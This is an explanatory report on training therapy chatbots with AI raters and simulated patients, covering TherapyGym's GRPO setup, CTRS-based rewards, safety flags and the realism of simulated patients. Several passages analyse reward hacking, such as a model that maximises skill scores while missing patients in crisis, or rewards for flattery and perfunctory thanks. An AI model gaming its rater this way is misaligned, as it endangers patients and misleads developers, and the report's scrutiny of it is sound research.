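# AI feedback and simulated patients in the training of therapy chatbots

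## What is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and why simulate patients?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a method for training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to produce outputs that another AI model rates highly. It grew out of an older method in which people rated the outputs. Developers first used RLAIF for general-purpose assistants. Some now use it for chatbots that provide psychotherapy or conduct psychiatric intake interviews, with a language model also playing the patient. A therapy chatbot can then complete thousands of scored practice sessions without any human taking part. It is an open question how far improvement in these sessions carries over to human patients.

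### The three roles

The trained model plays the therapist, and training changes only its behaviour. The simulated patient is a language model instructed to talk like a particular person seeking help. The AI rater, also called an LLM judge or an autorater, is a language model that evaluates the conversation.

In an invented example, the simulated patient is instructed to play an accountant who has missed two days of work since her manager criticized a report. It opens by saying that everyone at the office must think she is useless. The model being trained replies that this sounds painful, and asks what exactly the manager said and what went through her mind at that moment. The AI rater is instructed to score, from 0 to 6, how well the therapist helps patients examine their own thoughts, and it outputs a 4. On a second run of the same case, the model being trained replies that nobody could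 think such a thing of someone so capable, and suggests a hot bath and an early night. The rater outputs a 1.

Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that replies like the first become slightly more probable and replies like the second slightly less. The reward is the quantity that training is set up to increase, which here is the rater's score. The process includes no explanation of why the first reply was better. Whatever earns high scores becomes more common, whether the reasons for those scores are good or bad.

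### From human labels to AI labels

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Each such record is a preference label. Nobody can sit beside a training run and judge every output, so developers use the labels to fit a preference model, a separate network that assigns any response a single number, r. The usual recipe turns the gap between two of these numbers into a probability:

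P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if response A leads by two points, its chance is about 88%. Fitting the preference model means choosing its scores so that these probabilities match the choices people made. The model being trained then practises producing responses, and the preference model scores them. So even in RLHF, the reward comes directly from an AI model, which is fitted to human labels, typically tens of thousands of them.

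In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced the human labels for harm in this process with labels from AI, but kept human labels for helpfulness. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain English, which they called a constitution. First they gave a model requests designed to draw out harmful answers, had it criticize each answer against one of the principles and rewrite it, and trained the model on the rewrites. Next they had the improved model produce two answers to each harmful request, and asked a language model, in a multiple-choice question, which answer fitted a principle better. They trained a preference model on the resulting labels, then followed the ordinary RLHF procedure.

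Crowdworkers, who are paid online raters, preferred the finished assistant to earlier ones that had learned from human labels for harm. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Those who labelled the earlier training data had mistakenly rewarded evasion, so the earlier assistants learned to avoid answering, sometimes for the rest of a conversation.

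*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee and colleagues, 2023) made a more direct comparison by training models on AI labels and on human labels for the same three text-generation tasks. People who saw the outputs side by side preferred the two at similar rates. AI labels helped even when the labeller was an exact copy of the model at the start of its training. Using the labeller's score directly as the reward worked better than using a preference model. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) also uses the labeller's score directly, to train a therapy chatbot.

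The 2023 result does not settle the question for therapy, because it came from tasks such as summarizing a text, where a lay reader can judge the output almost immediately. It is much harder to judge whether a therapist has picked the right thought to question, and a clinician is best placed to do so.

AI feedback has not completely replaced human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLAIF as replacing a person's probability of preferring one answer with an AI model's. Developers then have to find out how well the AI's preferences match human judgement and how their bias affects the model that learns from them. Many developers keep some human supervision for this reason. Anthropic still uses a constitution in training its Claude models. The version it published in January 2026 mostly explains why the model should act in certain ways,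 while the previous one listed standalone principles.

The feedback can take several forms. Bai and colleagues had the rater choose between two answers. In the accountant example, the rater sees both replies and picks the first. Such labels are easy to produce, but they don't record why the chosen reply was better, and Huang and colleagues object that they cover the clinical side of a conversation poorly. A rubric gives a separate score for each of several named skills, so a developer can see that the first reply did well at exploring thoughts but got no points for agreeing on a task to try before the next session. However, a skill missing from the rubric earns no reward.

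Or the developer can prompt the simulated patient to report, in character, how satisfied she is after the conversation. This seems closest to what therapy is for, but a patient may like reassurance more than a question that makes her think. The accountant could easily give a higher rating to the reply that suggests a hot bath.

### Why real patients rarely take part

Human patients could in principle fill the second role. One obstacle is that the training method compares better and worse conversations, so it needs the worse ones too. A developer would have to have distressed people talk repeatedly with an untested system, including versions that are plainly bad at therapy. Huang and colleagues cite risk management, consent and repeated exposure to weak models as their reasons for using a simulator.

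Human trainees pose a milder form of the same problem. Lawrence, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues (2025), in *A Case for Leveraging Generative AI to Expand and Enhance Training*, cite findings that when clinicians have just learned a new treatment, their first few clients do worse than later ones. They propose that people practise on simulated clients, and they consider therapist chatbots a far riskier use of AI. Still, simulated clients spare real patients from a beginner's mistakes, whether the beginner is a person or a chatbot.

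Scale is another reason to use AI raters as well as simulated patients. Huang and colleagues draw on about 13,000 patient profiles for training and generate several whole conversations for each, while their two licensed practitioners rated 116 conversations by hand. Lawrence and colleagues put the number of mental health providers worldwide at 13 per 100,000 people, and scoring practice transcripts would take time away from their patients.

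Recordings of past therapy sessions might avoid these problems, but they are hard to get. Therapy is "rarely recorded and even more rarely transcribed", according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Some developers have tried to buy recordings. ClearHealthCosts (2024), a health news site, reported on an advertisement offering $50 for each recorded session of at least 45 minutes, with both therapist and patient clearly audible. A psychologist in WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated* advised people to ask their therapist's permission before recording, and to be cautious about uploading sessions for money.

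Companies that deliver therapy by text message already hold therapy conversations that can be used to train a chatbot. Annie Gilbertson, a reporter at the nonprofit newsroom Proof News, told Hepburn in *What’s Happening With All Your Therapy App Messages?*, a 2026 podcast episode, that the telehealth company Talkspace had collected 140 million message exchanges and used them to build its own AI model. Talkspace released the resulting chatbot, Tee, in June 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice* gives a larger figure of about 450 million pieces of data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes, and adds that clinicians tested and trained the model. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reported in August that Talkspace and the makers of Ash, another mental health chatbot, were bringing similar products to market. Gilbertson had seen no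 research testing Talkspace's claim that training on mental health data makes Tee safer than a general chatbot.

The patients' consent to this is thin. According to Gilbertson, they agree by accepting a privacy policy, and anyone who declines cannot use the service. Experts she consulted suggested something closer to the informed consent of a university study, where a researcher explains the uses and the risks. Stored messages also have a way of turning up elsewhere. Gilbertson described a nurse practitioner in Kansas who sued her employer for pregnancy discrimination, after which the employer's lawyers subpoenaed her Talkspace records, transcripts included, and used them against her. (Talkspace maintains that it has never released transcripts itself.)

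Even with better consent, recordings would have a technical limit. A transcript contains only one patient's answers to one therapist's questions. If the model being trained asks the accountant something her therapist never asked, the transcript has no reply. A model can learn to imitate the therapist from recordings alone, but they give it no evidence of how the conversation would have gone if the therapist had asked a different question. A simulated patient produces an answer to any question, which makes it convenient but also causes much of the trouble with it.

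### What developers borrowed from clinical training

Medical schools were using stand-ins for patients long before language models existed. These standardized patients are people, usually trained actors, who perform a scripted case so that every student faces the same one. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, cite meta-analyses in which such practice improved trainees' communication and confidence. However, Lawrence and colleagues note that trainees often find the actors less realistic, that they are difficult to schedule, and that it isn't feasible to have them play out a full course of treatment. Medical educators sometimes call the actors "simulated patients" too, but this report uses that term only for language models and calls the humans standardized patients.

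The most important rubric, the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), also comes from the training of human therapists. It measures how well a therapist delivers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that helps people notice and test the thoughts and habits that keep their distress going. A trained rater goes through a whole session and scores 11 items from 0 (the skill is absent) to 6 (the therapist applied it skilfully and consistently). Some items cover how the therapist runs the session, such as setting an agenda, asking for feedback, pacing and assigning homework. Others cover the relationship, such as understanding and collaboration. The rest cover the core of the treatment, including guided discovery, which is roughly what the accountant's first therapist was doing by asking what went through her mind.

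The CTRS appeals to developers because it gives a session numerical scores and accredited CBT programmes already use it for supervision. But it measures the therapist's work in one school of therapy. A patient can leave a high-scoring session no better than before, and the scale is of little use for a psychiatric intake interview, where the task is to gather a history.

Developers who use an AI rater to score conversations on the CTRS have to show that its scores resemble a clinician's, and they report two kinds of statistic. A rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree when they rank the same conversations from worst to best. A chance-corrected agreement score measures how much more often, or more closely, two raters' scores match than they would by chance. An AI rater that scores every session exactly two points above the clinician has a perfect rank correlation but poor agreement.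 The extra two points don't affect training that only compares conversations with one another, but they matter a great deal if the developer uses the scores to claim that the chatbot has reached a satisfactory standard.

### Two different errors

Suppose the rater gives the hot-bath reply a 5 because it is warm and fluent. The rater has misjudged the conversation. A clinician can catch this error by scoring the same transcript, and a better rater would not make it.

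Suppose instead that the trained model asks its good question and the simulated patient replies, in complete sentences, that she has identified a core belief of worthlessness and would like to challenge it. The rater gives the session a high score, and a clinician who reads the transcript agrees that the therapist did well. The score is sound, but no real patient would reply this way, so the model is learning to treat patients unlike real ones.

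Early simulated patients behaved rather like this. Louie and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave the language model GPT-3.5 a profile with depressive symptoms and simple instructions to play the patient. The model described the patient's emotions in formal, diagnostic language, and expert clinicians found the result inauthentic. More careful instructions help, but a simulated patient that sounds realistic can still respond unrealistically. In Louie and colleagues' own experiment, 94 novice counsellors practised on simulated patients that counselling experts had helped to design. Those who practised without feedback became less empathetic, by about half a standard deviation. One explanation the researchers offer is that the simulated patients reacted the same way to empathetic and unempathetic statements, so the counsellors had no reason to keep making the effort. Those who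 also received AI feedback on their replies did not become less empathetic. The learners were people and the session lasted 75 minutes, so the result is at most a hint about what happens to a language model over thousands of sessions.

Most research on RLAIF has had little reason to consider this second error. Bai and colleagues had their model answer requests from a ready-made collection, and no simulated person had to react to the answers. Lee and colleagues left open the question of what happens when language models stand in for both the human and the assistant. Developers of therapy chatbots now work with that setup, and they can't find out whether their simulated patients are realistic by having clinicians rescore transcripts, however many clinicians take part. They need to compare the simulated patients with real ones. Satisfaction reports from the simulated patient are the hardest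 feedback to check, because the same model produces both the patient's side of the conversation and the rating.

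## How is a therapy model trained on AI ratings, step by step?

TherapyGym is a useful example because Huang and colleagues at Stanford published its prompts, reward formula and running costs. The trained model is Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Google's similarly sized Gemma3-4B plays the patients, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, is the AI rater. The main training run took less than four and a half hours and would cost about $700 at public prices, including $576 for the rater.

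### The patients and their conversations

Each simulated patient starts from a written profile. Huang and colleagues took 106 profiles from Patient-Ψ, an earlier project that built simulated patients for training clinicians. Each profile resembles a CBT therapist's case notes, with the patient's history, core beliefs and coping habits, and a recent situation with the thoughts and feelings it set off. One profile describes a man who gets excited about new projects and abandons them when they become difficult. He believes he is worthless and unwanted. He is stuck on building a website, and he looks for approval on social media instead of working on it. The patient model is prompted to let the patient's beliefs influence its replies without quoting them, to reveal deeper problems gradually, and to use at most three sentences per reply.

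To get more variety, Huang and colleagues expanded the 106 profiles to 13,093 with TreeSynth, a method that divides the range of possible cases into increasingly narrow branches and generates examples for each. They compared 20 new profiles with 20 originals on six criteria. The new ones scored at least as well on all six, and the largest improvement was in how much a profile read like a clinician's note. Most of the criteria concern whether a profile is complete and coherent and uses CBT terms correctly. Real cases are often less tidy, so high scores don't show that the profiles cover the people who would use a therapy chatbot.

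A conversation has ten turns, five for each side, which Huang and colleagues liken to an online session of 10 to 15 minutes. The therapist model gets a two-sentence prompt to act as a professional CBT therapist providing help online and to be colloquial and concise. For each profile, the model being trained holds four separate conversations with the patient, which differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The main run had 280 rounds with 16 profiles in each, which makes 17,920 conversations and uses at most about a third of the profiles.

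### From ratings to a reward

The AI rater receives each finished conversation with the CTRS scoring guide. It outputs a score from 0 to 6 for each of the 11 skills, and four yes-or-no safety flags. One flag is for giving advice about medication. The others are for failing to address a crisis, abuse, or a severe problem with daily functioning. Nine of the skills count towards the reward:

R = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 6 − 0.1 × F

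Here s₁ to s₉ are the nine scores and F is the number of safety flags. The general formula allows a different weight for each skill and each flag, but Huang and colleagues kept the weights equal.

Taken literally, this formula gives safety very little weight. One extra point on a single skill adds about 0.17, so a therapist that ignored a suicidal patient could more than offset the penalty by improving its pacing from 3 to 4. The training probably didn't work this way, because the sum could reach 9, while the published reward curves stay below 0.7 and their caption describes the reward as a weighted average. If Huang and colleagues averaged the nine skills instead of adding them, a safety flag lowers the reward as much as losing five points of skill. Anyone who reuses the formula would need to check which version is in the code, because safety counts nine times as much, relative to skill,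 when the scores are averaged.

### How the rewards change the model

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the four conversations about one patient with each other. Each conversation gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the four conversations with the accountant earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.5, and their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, is about 0.255. The first conversation's advantage is (0.2 − 0.5) / 0.255, or about −1.2. The others get about −0.4, 0 and 1.6. Training then makes the therapist's words in the last conversation more probable and those in the first two less probable, while the third conversation has no effect.

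The adjustment applies to each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Let r be the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model produced the conversation. Training tries to increase the average of this quantity over all the therapist's tokens:

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function limits r to a narrow range around 1. If ε were 0.2, once the probability of a token from a good conversation had risen by 20%, raising it further would not increase the objective. This keeps one lucky conversation from changing the model too much in a single update.

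Every token in a conversation gets the same advantage. If the best conversation with the accountant includes a good question and some clumsy flattery, training reinforces both equally. Over thousands of conversations, the reinforcement of flattery should cancel out, but only if flattery appears as often in bad conversations as in good ones.

The method also judges conversations only against one another, not against a fixed standard. Rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.09 produce the same advantages as in the example above, so the best of four poor conversations gets as much reinforcement as an excellent one. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that patient.

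Comparing conversations within a group also cancels some of the rater's errors. For example, if the rater scores conversations with a particular patient too high, the comparison doesn't change, because all four involve that patient. Errors that favour one way of talking over another still affect training.

### What changed after training

The two licensed practitioners who had rated conversations by hand also scored 20 conversations from the untrained model and 20 from the trained one, without knowing which was which. The AI rater scored the same conversations. In the table, the highest possible skill score is 1, and the bottom row gives the average rate of the four kinds of safety violation.

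| | Clinicians, before | Clinicians, after | AI rater, before | AI rater, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine skills | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Setting an agenda | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Asking for feedback | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Focusing on key thoughts | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Assigning homework | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Safety violations | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

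These figures come from the revised paper. In the February 2026 version, the clinicians' average rose from 0.10 to 0.60, and the AI rater's scores were the same as in the revised paper. In both versions, the model went from almost no CBT skill to slightly above the scale's satisfactory level, which is 3 out of 6.

Twenty conversations are enough to establish a difference this large. The practitioners are coauthors of the paper, and they may have been able to guess which conversations came from the trained model because it talks so differently. But an outside clinician who scored ten conversations of each kind found a similar improvement, from 0.19 to 0.69. We can be fairly confident that the trained model shows more CBT skill with simulated patients.

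Twenty conversations are too few to make the safety figures reliable, though. With four possible violations in each, there are 80 judgements per condition. Before training, the clinicians and the AI rater each found about 30 violations. Afterwards, the clinicians found about 16 and the rater about 10. The gap between 0.20 and 0.13 is therefore a difference of about six judgements, which could easily be chance. It is still worth testing on a larger sample, because the rater had erred in the opposite direction on earlier conversations, flagging far more violations than the clinicians did. Training may have removed the things the rater flags faster than the things clinicians object to.

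Huang and colleagues also trained a version without the safety penalty. The AI rater gave it an average skill score of 0.53 and a violation rate of 0.43, slightly worse than before any training. It failed to address a crisis in 70% of conversations, compared with 60% for the untrained model and 10% for the version with the penalty. Yet the rater scored it higher for understanding the patient (0.87) than the version with the penalty (0.77).

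They suggest that without the penalty, the model learns to exploit the skill scores in ways that make it less safe. But the difference from the untrained model is only about four judgements, if this test also used 20 conversations. A simpler explanation is that none of the nine skills specifically rewards noticing that a patient is in danger, so training on skills alone had little effect on safety. Either way, a model can get a high CTRS score and still miss a crisis.

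It is also unclear how much of the improvement required training. Huang and colleagues tried GEPA, a method that automatically rewrites the therapist's prompt without changing the model. In this comparison, the untrained model scored 0.23 with the original prompt and 0.49 with the rewritten one, while training with GRPO reached 0.59. Rewriting the prompt thus achieved almost three quarters of the gain from GRPO. This makes sense, since the original two-sentence prompt doesn't mention agendas or homework.

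For homework, the rewritten prompt did better than GRPO, with 0.34 against 0.17, probably because GRPO can only reinforce what the model tries, and the untrained model almost never assigned homework. A developer could presumably combine the two by starting GRPO from the rewritten prompt.

The published transcripts give a sense of what the higher scores mean. In one, the patient is anxious about being intimate with a partner again. By its third turn, the trained therapist model has told the patient that they are "assuming the worst without evidence", though it hasn't asked for any evidence. None of its five turns, as printed, contains a question. In the annotations, it still gets credit for setting an agenda, identifying automatic thoughts and assigning homework. The patient cooperates, saying, "I can see how my need for control is a defense".

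In another, much better transcript, a patient's project has fallen apart, and the therapist asks them to name one moment when they thought it had to be perfect and to say what happened right after.

### How far can the rater's validation be trusted?

Huang and colleagues tested three models as raters on their 116 hand-scored conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best when its prompt included examples of each skill, with an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' scores. Both practitioners had scored 23 of the conversations, and their scores correlated at 0.58 on average. So the model agreed with a practitioner about as well as the two practitioners agreed with each other, although its correlation for setting an agenda was only 0.30. The 0.56 is probably a little high, because the researchers used the same conversations to choose the best setup and to measure its performance.

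The 116 conversations also varied more in quality than those the rater scores in training. Seven different language models played the therapist, some much better than others. In training, the rater has to rank four conversations between the same therapist model and the same patient, which are likely to be much more alike. Correlations generally fall when the range of quality narrows. Nobody has measured how well this rater's ranking of such a group matches a clinician's, although GRPO depends on that ranking.

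The February version reported that the safety flags were 99% accurate, but accuracy works out to about 80% from the counts the revision gives for 97 conversations. The rater raised 129 flags, and the clinicians agreed with 61 of them. It missed 10 of the 71 violations that the clinicians found.

Huang and colleagues defend this balance by arguing that missing a violation is much worse than raising a false alarm. That is a good argument for a screening tool whose flags go to a person. In training, no person reviews the flags, and every false one lowers the reward of a conversation that clinicians considered safe. They also tried heavier penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 per flag, but rewards often turned negative and training became unstable. False flags may be the reason. Negative rewards shouldn't matter by themselves, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. But with a heavy penalty, the flags largely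 determine which conversation gets the highest reward, and about half of them are wrong.

The rater did well on recordings of 133 counselling sessions led by human clinicians, which others had already labelled as high or low quality. For a random pair of sessions, one from each group, there is a 93% chance that the rater scored the high-quality one higher. The high-quality sessions averaged 0.42 on the nine skills in the reward, well below the trained chatbot's 0.59. But these were counselling sessions in general, and a good one may have no formal agenda or homework, so the gap doesn't show that a small chatbot is better than a good counsellor. It does show that this rater's scores are hard to compare across different kinds of conversation.

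Huang and colleagues left guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques out of the reward because the two practitioners agreed too little when rating them. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.23 for guided discovery and 0.35 for techniques. Leaving out scores that experts can't agree on is reasonable, but it means the therapy model gets no direct reward for guided discovery, the central skill in CBT.

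The cutoff between reliable and unreliable skills is also rather arbitrary. It was 0.4 in February and is 0.35 in the revision. Agreement on interpersonal effectiveness is 0.37 in the revision, so it stays among the reliable skills. The agreement figures come from only 23 conversations, and each has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.45.

The AI rater's scores also rose for the two unrewarded skills, from 0.11 to 0.75 for guided discovery and from 0.07 to 0.63 for techniques. Perhaps a model that learns to focus on key thoughts also learns to ask good questions about them, or perhaps the rater scores everything higher once a conversation sounds like CBT. Human ratings would normally settle which explanation is right, but the practitioners agreed least on these two skills.

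OpenAI's o3-mini played the patient in the 116 conversations used to validate the rater, but Gemma3-4B played the patient in training. The choice of patient model seems to affect the scores. The untrained Qwen model averaged about 0.32 on the nine skills with o3-mini as the patient and 0.16 with Gemma. Those tests used different profiles and few conversations, so the patient model may not explain the whole difference.

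Huang and colleagues also tested the trained model with two simulated patients not used in its training. Its average score over all 11 skills rose from 0.19 to 0.59 with one and from 0.16 to 0.62 with the other, so the model hasn't just learned to exploit patterns specific to Gemma. However, the same AI rater produced all of these scores, so the test provides little evidence about whether the rater is equally accurate with every patient.

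Huang and colleagues measured the rater's accuracy on conversations by models that had never trained on its scores. After 17,920 rated conversations, the trained model may have learned ways of talking that the rater scores higher than a clinician would. To check for this, the researchers used two other AI raters, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which also scored the trained model well above the untrained one. In a separate test, they inserted CBT phrases into 320 sessions without otherwise improving them. This more than tripled the number of CBT terms but very slightly lowered the scores. Making the replies longer didn't raise the scores either.

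These checks rule out the crudest tricks but not subtler ones, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because training can reinforce any trick that raises the rating, including those nobody anticipated. The best reassurance is that the clinicians' average for the trained model, 0.57, is close to the rater's 0.59. Still, two raters can agree on an average while disagreeing about which conversations are good. The obvious next step would be to recalculate the rank correlation using only the trained model's conversations.

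### Learning from pairs of replies

GRPO keeps producing new conversations as the model improves. Developers can instead collect comparisons once and train on them with direct preference optimization (DPO). Each example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, and DPO raises the probability of the first relative to the second without a separate preference model.

Huang and colleagues tried this with the same rater and about the same number of rated conversations. They had the untrained model hold four conversations for each of about 4,500 profiles, and paired the best conversation with the worst whenever their rewards differed by at least 0.05. The resulting model scored 0.34, compared with 0.59 for GRPO. One probable reason is that all the pairs come from the untrained model, so as training goes on, they increasingly concern choices the improved model no longer faces.

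Preference pairs are more common for single replies than for whole conversations. PsychoCounsel, by Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), contains about 36,000 such pairs, which are used to train both a reward model and counselling models. Huang and colleagues list it among projects that build their preference data from automatic rewards, so its labels count as AI feedback. According to their summary, the counselling models scored better than general-purpose models. But a single reply gives little evidence of whether a therapist can set an agenda and stick to it, or return to something the patient mentioned ten minutes earlier.

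Tahir (2025), in *The Thinking Therapist*, used pairs to teach a small Llama model acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), a relative of CBT that tries to change how people relate to painful thoughts rather than remove them. A larger model, Mistral-Large, wrote 100 therapy transcripts, playing both patient and therapist. Another AI model checked the replies and sent weak ones back for revision. Tahir then scored the transcripts on two clinical scales and kept the best 50 for training.

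Tahir compared two ways of using the 50 transcripts. One was plain imitation of the therapist's replies. The other was odds ratio policy optimization (ORPO), which imitates the preferred replies and also pushes up this ratio:

odds(preferred reply) / odds(rejected reply), where odds = P / (1 − P)

Each version then held 150 sessions with simulated patients. On a scale of faithfulness to ACT, the original model averaged 26.3, the imitating model 22.1 and the ORPO model 29.5. Versions that wrote out their reasoning before each reply ranked in the same order, although the reasoning helped the imitating model considerably. The ORPO model's advantage over the original was moderate. Among the versions with written reasoning, it beat the original in 60% of sessions.

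Tahir's explanation is that imitation teaches a model the content of the examples, while preference training teaches it the manner of a good therapist. That may be right, but Tahir doesn't explain where the rejected replies came from, which makes the result hard to interpret. If they came from a weaker model, the model trained with ORPO may have learned to avoid the weaker model's quirks, which may have nothing to do with therapy.

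The final scores also came from an AI rater, a version of Mistral-Large that Tahir had adjusted using human ratings. The original Mistral-Large had written the training transcripts. A bias toward its own style can't fully explain the scores, because the model trained to imitate those transcripts scored worst. No human patients or independent clinicians took part in the test.

Imitation also did badly in TherapyGym. When Huang and colleagues trained their model to copy human therapists' replies from real session transcripts, its score fell from 0.23 to 0.15. Either a small model learns little from copying one reply at a time or, more worryingly, the AI rater scores the way human therapists talk too low.

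Tahir had also considered GRPO with AI raters, but dropped it after repeated training failures. Tahir cited cost, the model's small size and the difficulty of getting a smooth reward. Tied scores, for instance, give GRPO no training signal.

### Using the patient's reaction as the reward

The methods so far reward what the therapist does. A developer can also reward the effect on the simulated patient. Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, did this for a chatbot that offers emotional support, a looser task than therapy. At each turn the chatbot aims to bring out particular values in the person it is talking to, such as independence or kindness. The reward for a reply depends on how often those values turn up in what the simulated patient writes next:

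R = N₁ + γN₂ + γ²N₃ + …

N₁ is the number of times the intended values appear in the patient's next message, N₂ the number in the message after that, and so on for a fixed number of messages. The factor γ makes later messages count for less. If γ were 0.5 and the counts were 2, 0 and 1, the reward would be 2.25. Kim and colleagues calculated this reward for two alternative replies at each turn. Whenever the two rewards differed enough, the pair became a training example for DPO.

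They had some evidence for choosing values. In an existing collection of support conversations between people, they looked at those who started at the maximum distress rating. Those whose distress fell the most expressed values about 7.9 times in their last four messages, compared with 6.5 times for those whose distress fell less. But perhaps people talk about what matters to them because they already feel better. If so, training a chatbot to draw out such talk would produce more of it without making people feel better. A simulated patient may also produce such talk very readily.

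Huang and colleagues (2025) describe reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards (RLVER), in which simulated users with modelled emotions supply the reward themselves, so the trained model learns to improve those emotions. The word "verifiable" deserves some scrutiny because it comes from training on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer against a known solution or run the code, and nobody has to judge whether the answer is good.

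An emotion score can be verifiable in a weaker sense than a mathematical answer. If the simulation follows fixed rules, anyone can rerun it on the same conversation and confirm that it produces the same score, which is useful for catching software errors and auditing a training run. This doesn't establish that the score is right. In mathematics, the correct answer exists independently of the program that checks it, but a simulated patient has no known state of mind apart from what the simulation generates, so there is no independent fact to check the score against. Developers want to know how a person would have felt after the same conversation, and rerunning the simulation can't establish that.

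Kim and colleagues give an example of how such a score can go wrong. They ran two messages through an AI model that measures how positive a text is. A perfunctory "Thank you" scored 0.758, while a message showing real willingness to change scored 0.583, probably because it admitted that the change wouldn't be easy. A chatbot trained on these scores would be rewarded more for getting polite thanks than for helping someone become willing to change.

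Even researchers who have noticed this problem find it hard to avoid. In their own tests, Kim and colleagues counted a conversation as finished once the simulated patient expressed gratitude and the same model scored the patient's emotion at 0.6 or higher, a standard the perfunctory "Thank you" would have met.

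## How do simulated patients differ from real ones?

The simplest simulated patient is a language model with a one-line persona, such as "You are a person living with moderately severe depression." The model has to make up everything else about the patient, from job to sleep habits. Developers who want more control add an explanation of the patient's problem, rules about what the patient withholds, or a mood that changes during the session.

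### How developers build one

A case formulation is a clinician's account of what caused a patient's problem and what keeps it going. For *Patient-Ψ*, Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024) had two clinical psychologists write the 106 formulations that TherapyGym later reused. Each connects eight elements. For the accountant in the earlier example, they might be a father who only noticed top marks (history), a belief that she is worthless (core belief), a rule that one mistake will expose her (intermediate belief), a habit of checking her work five times (coping strategy), her manager's criticism (situation), the idea that everyone must think she is useless (automatic thought), shame (emotion) and two days off work (behaviour). The prompt also sets a conversational style. Wang and colleagues chose six after interviewing clinicians and trainees: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, prone to tangents,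 and eager to please.

Even a reserved patient's prompt contains the whole formulation, including the father and the top marks, from the first turn. *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) instead withholds each such fact until the patient's trust reaches a set threshold on a scale from 1 to 4. Trust starts at 2.5, and after every exchange the system moves it up or down by 0.25 or 0.5, depending on what the therapist said and how this patient tends to relate to people. If the memory of the father has a threshold of 3.5, the therapist needs at least two very good replies, or four slightly good ones, before it can come up. When the therapist asks too early, the system marks the topic as sensitive without supplying the memory. It then picks an emotional reaction and a behaviour. If the behaviour is resistance, it also picks a form, such as a very short answer, a change of subject or open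 defensiveness. The model then writes the patient's reply.

*Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025) describes SimPatient, a system that simulates a patient whose state of mind changes. Counsellors use it to practise motivational interviewing, which draws out a person's own reasons for changing a habit, in this case drinking. Four numbers from 1 to 10 represent the patient's self-control, confidence, self-awareness and craving for the rewards of alcohol. A language model updates these numbers after each exchange, and another invents an event that happens between sessions, such as a relapse at a party.

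### Cooperation and disclosure

Developers added these parts because plain simulated patients are too easy to treat. Wang and colleagues asked 20 clinicians to talk both to Patient-Ψ and to GPT-4 with only a general description of a depressed or anxious patient. The clinicians found the plain version too forthcoming, and one said it was "almost like doing therapy with a therapist". They judged Patient-Ψ more realistic, by an average of 1.3 on a scale from −2 to 2. Steenstra and colleagues attribute the problem to the way general-purpose models are trained, which tends to make them agreeable and compliant, and so less able to play a man who doesn't want to stop drinking.

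Simulated patients also improve too fast. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared people with depressed patients simulated by seven language models under two prompting frameworks, one of them Patient-Ψ. Another language model sorted the patients' messages by whether the speaker was stuck in the problem, starting to reflect on it, or showing a change. Over 40% of the people were still stuck throughout the first 16 turns, while the simulated patients began moving on at about the third. People averaged 18 words per message. The simulated patients averaged between 64 and 319, depending on the setup, and hardly ever sent an emotionally neutral message after the first turn. TherapyGym limits replies to three sentences, which addresses their length but not how fast the simulated patients improve.

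The people in this comparison were actors and crowdworkers, who may not talk like patients in therapy. But 20 mental health professionals who read pairs of the simulated conversations made similar complaints, based on their own experience. They described the less realistic patients as polished, unusually self-aware and too quick to propose their own coping strategies.

*Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) found the same haste in German, comparing 64 chats in which a student played the client with 74 in which a language model did. The students used 59% of their sentences to explore the problem and 11% to solve it, while the simulated clients used 45% and 18%. The trainee counsellors used 23% of their sentences to steer or organize the conversation with human clients, but only 12% with simulated ones.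 The model, Mixtral 8x7B, is old, and the two sets of chats came from partly different groups of trainees, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the differences.

*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) has a better human comparison, with clients recruited online who talked to the same counselling chatbot as the simulated ones. Simulated clients with only a profile in their prompt revealed as much as 20% of its less obvious contents within a few turns, far more than the human clients did. A version that moves through stages revealed them more gradually, but the stages did less to stop the model from inventing facts. The average rate of statements without a basis in the client's profile was 0.55 for the profile-only clients, 0.47 for the staged ones and 0.07 for people.

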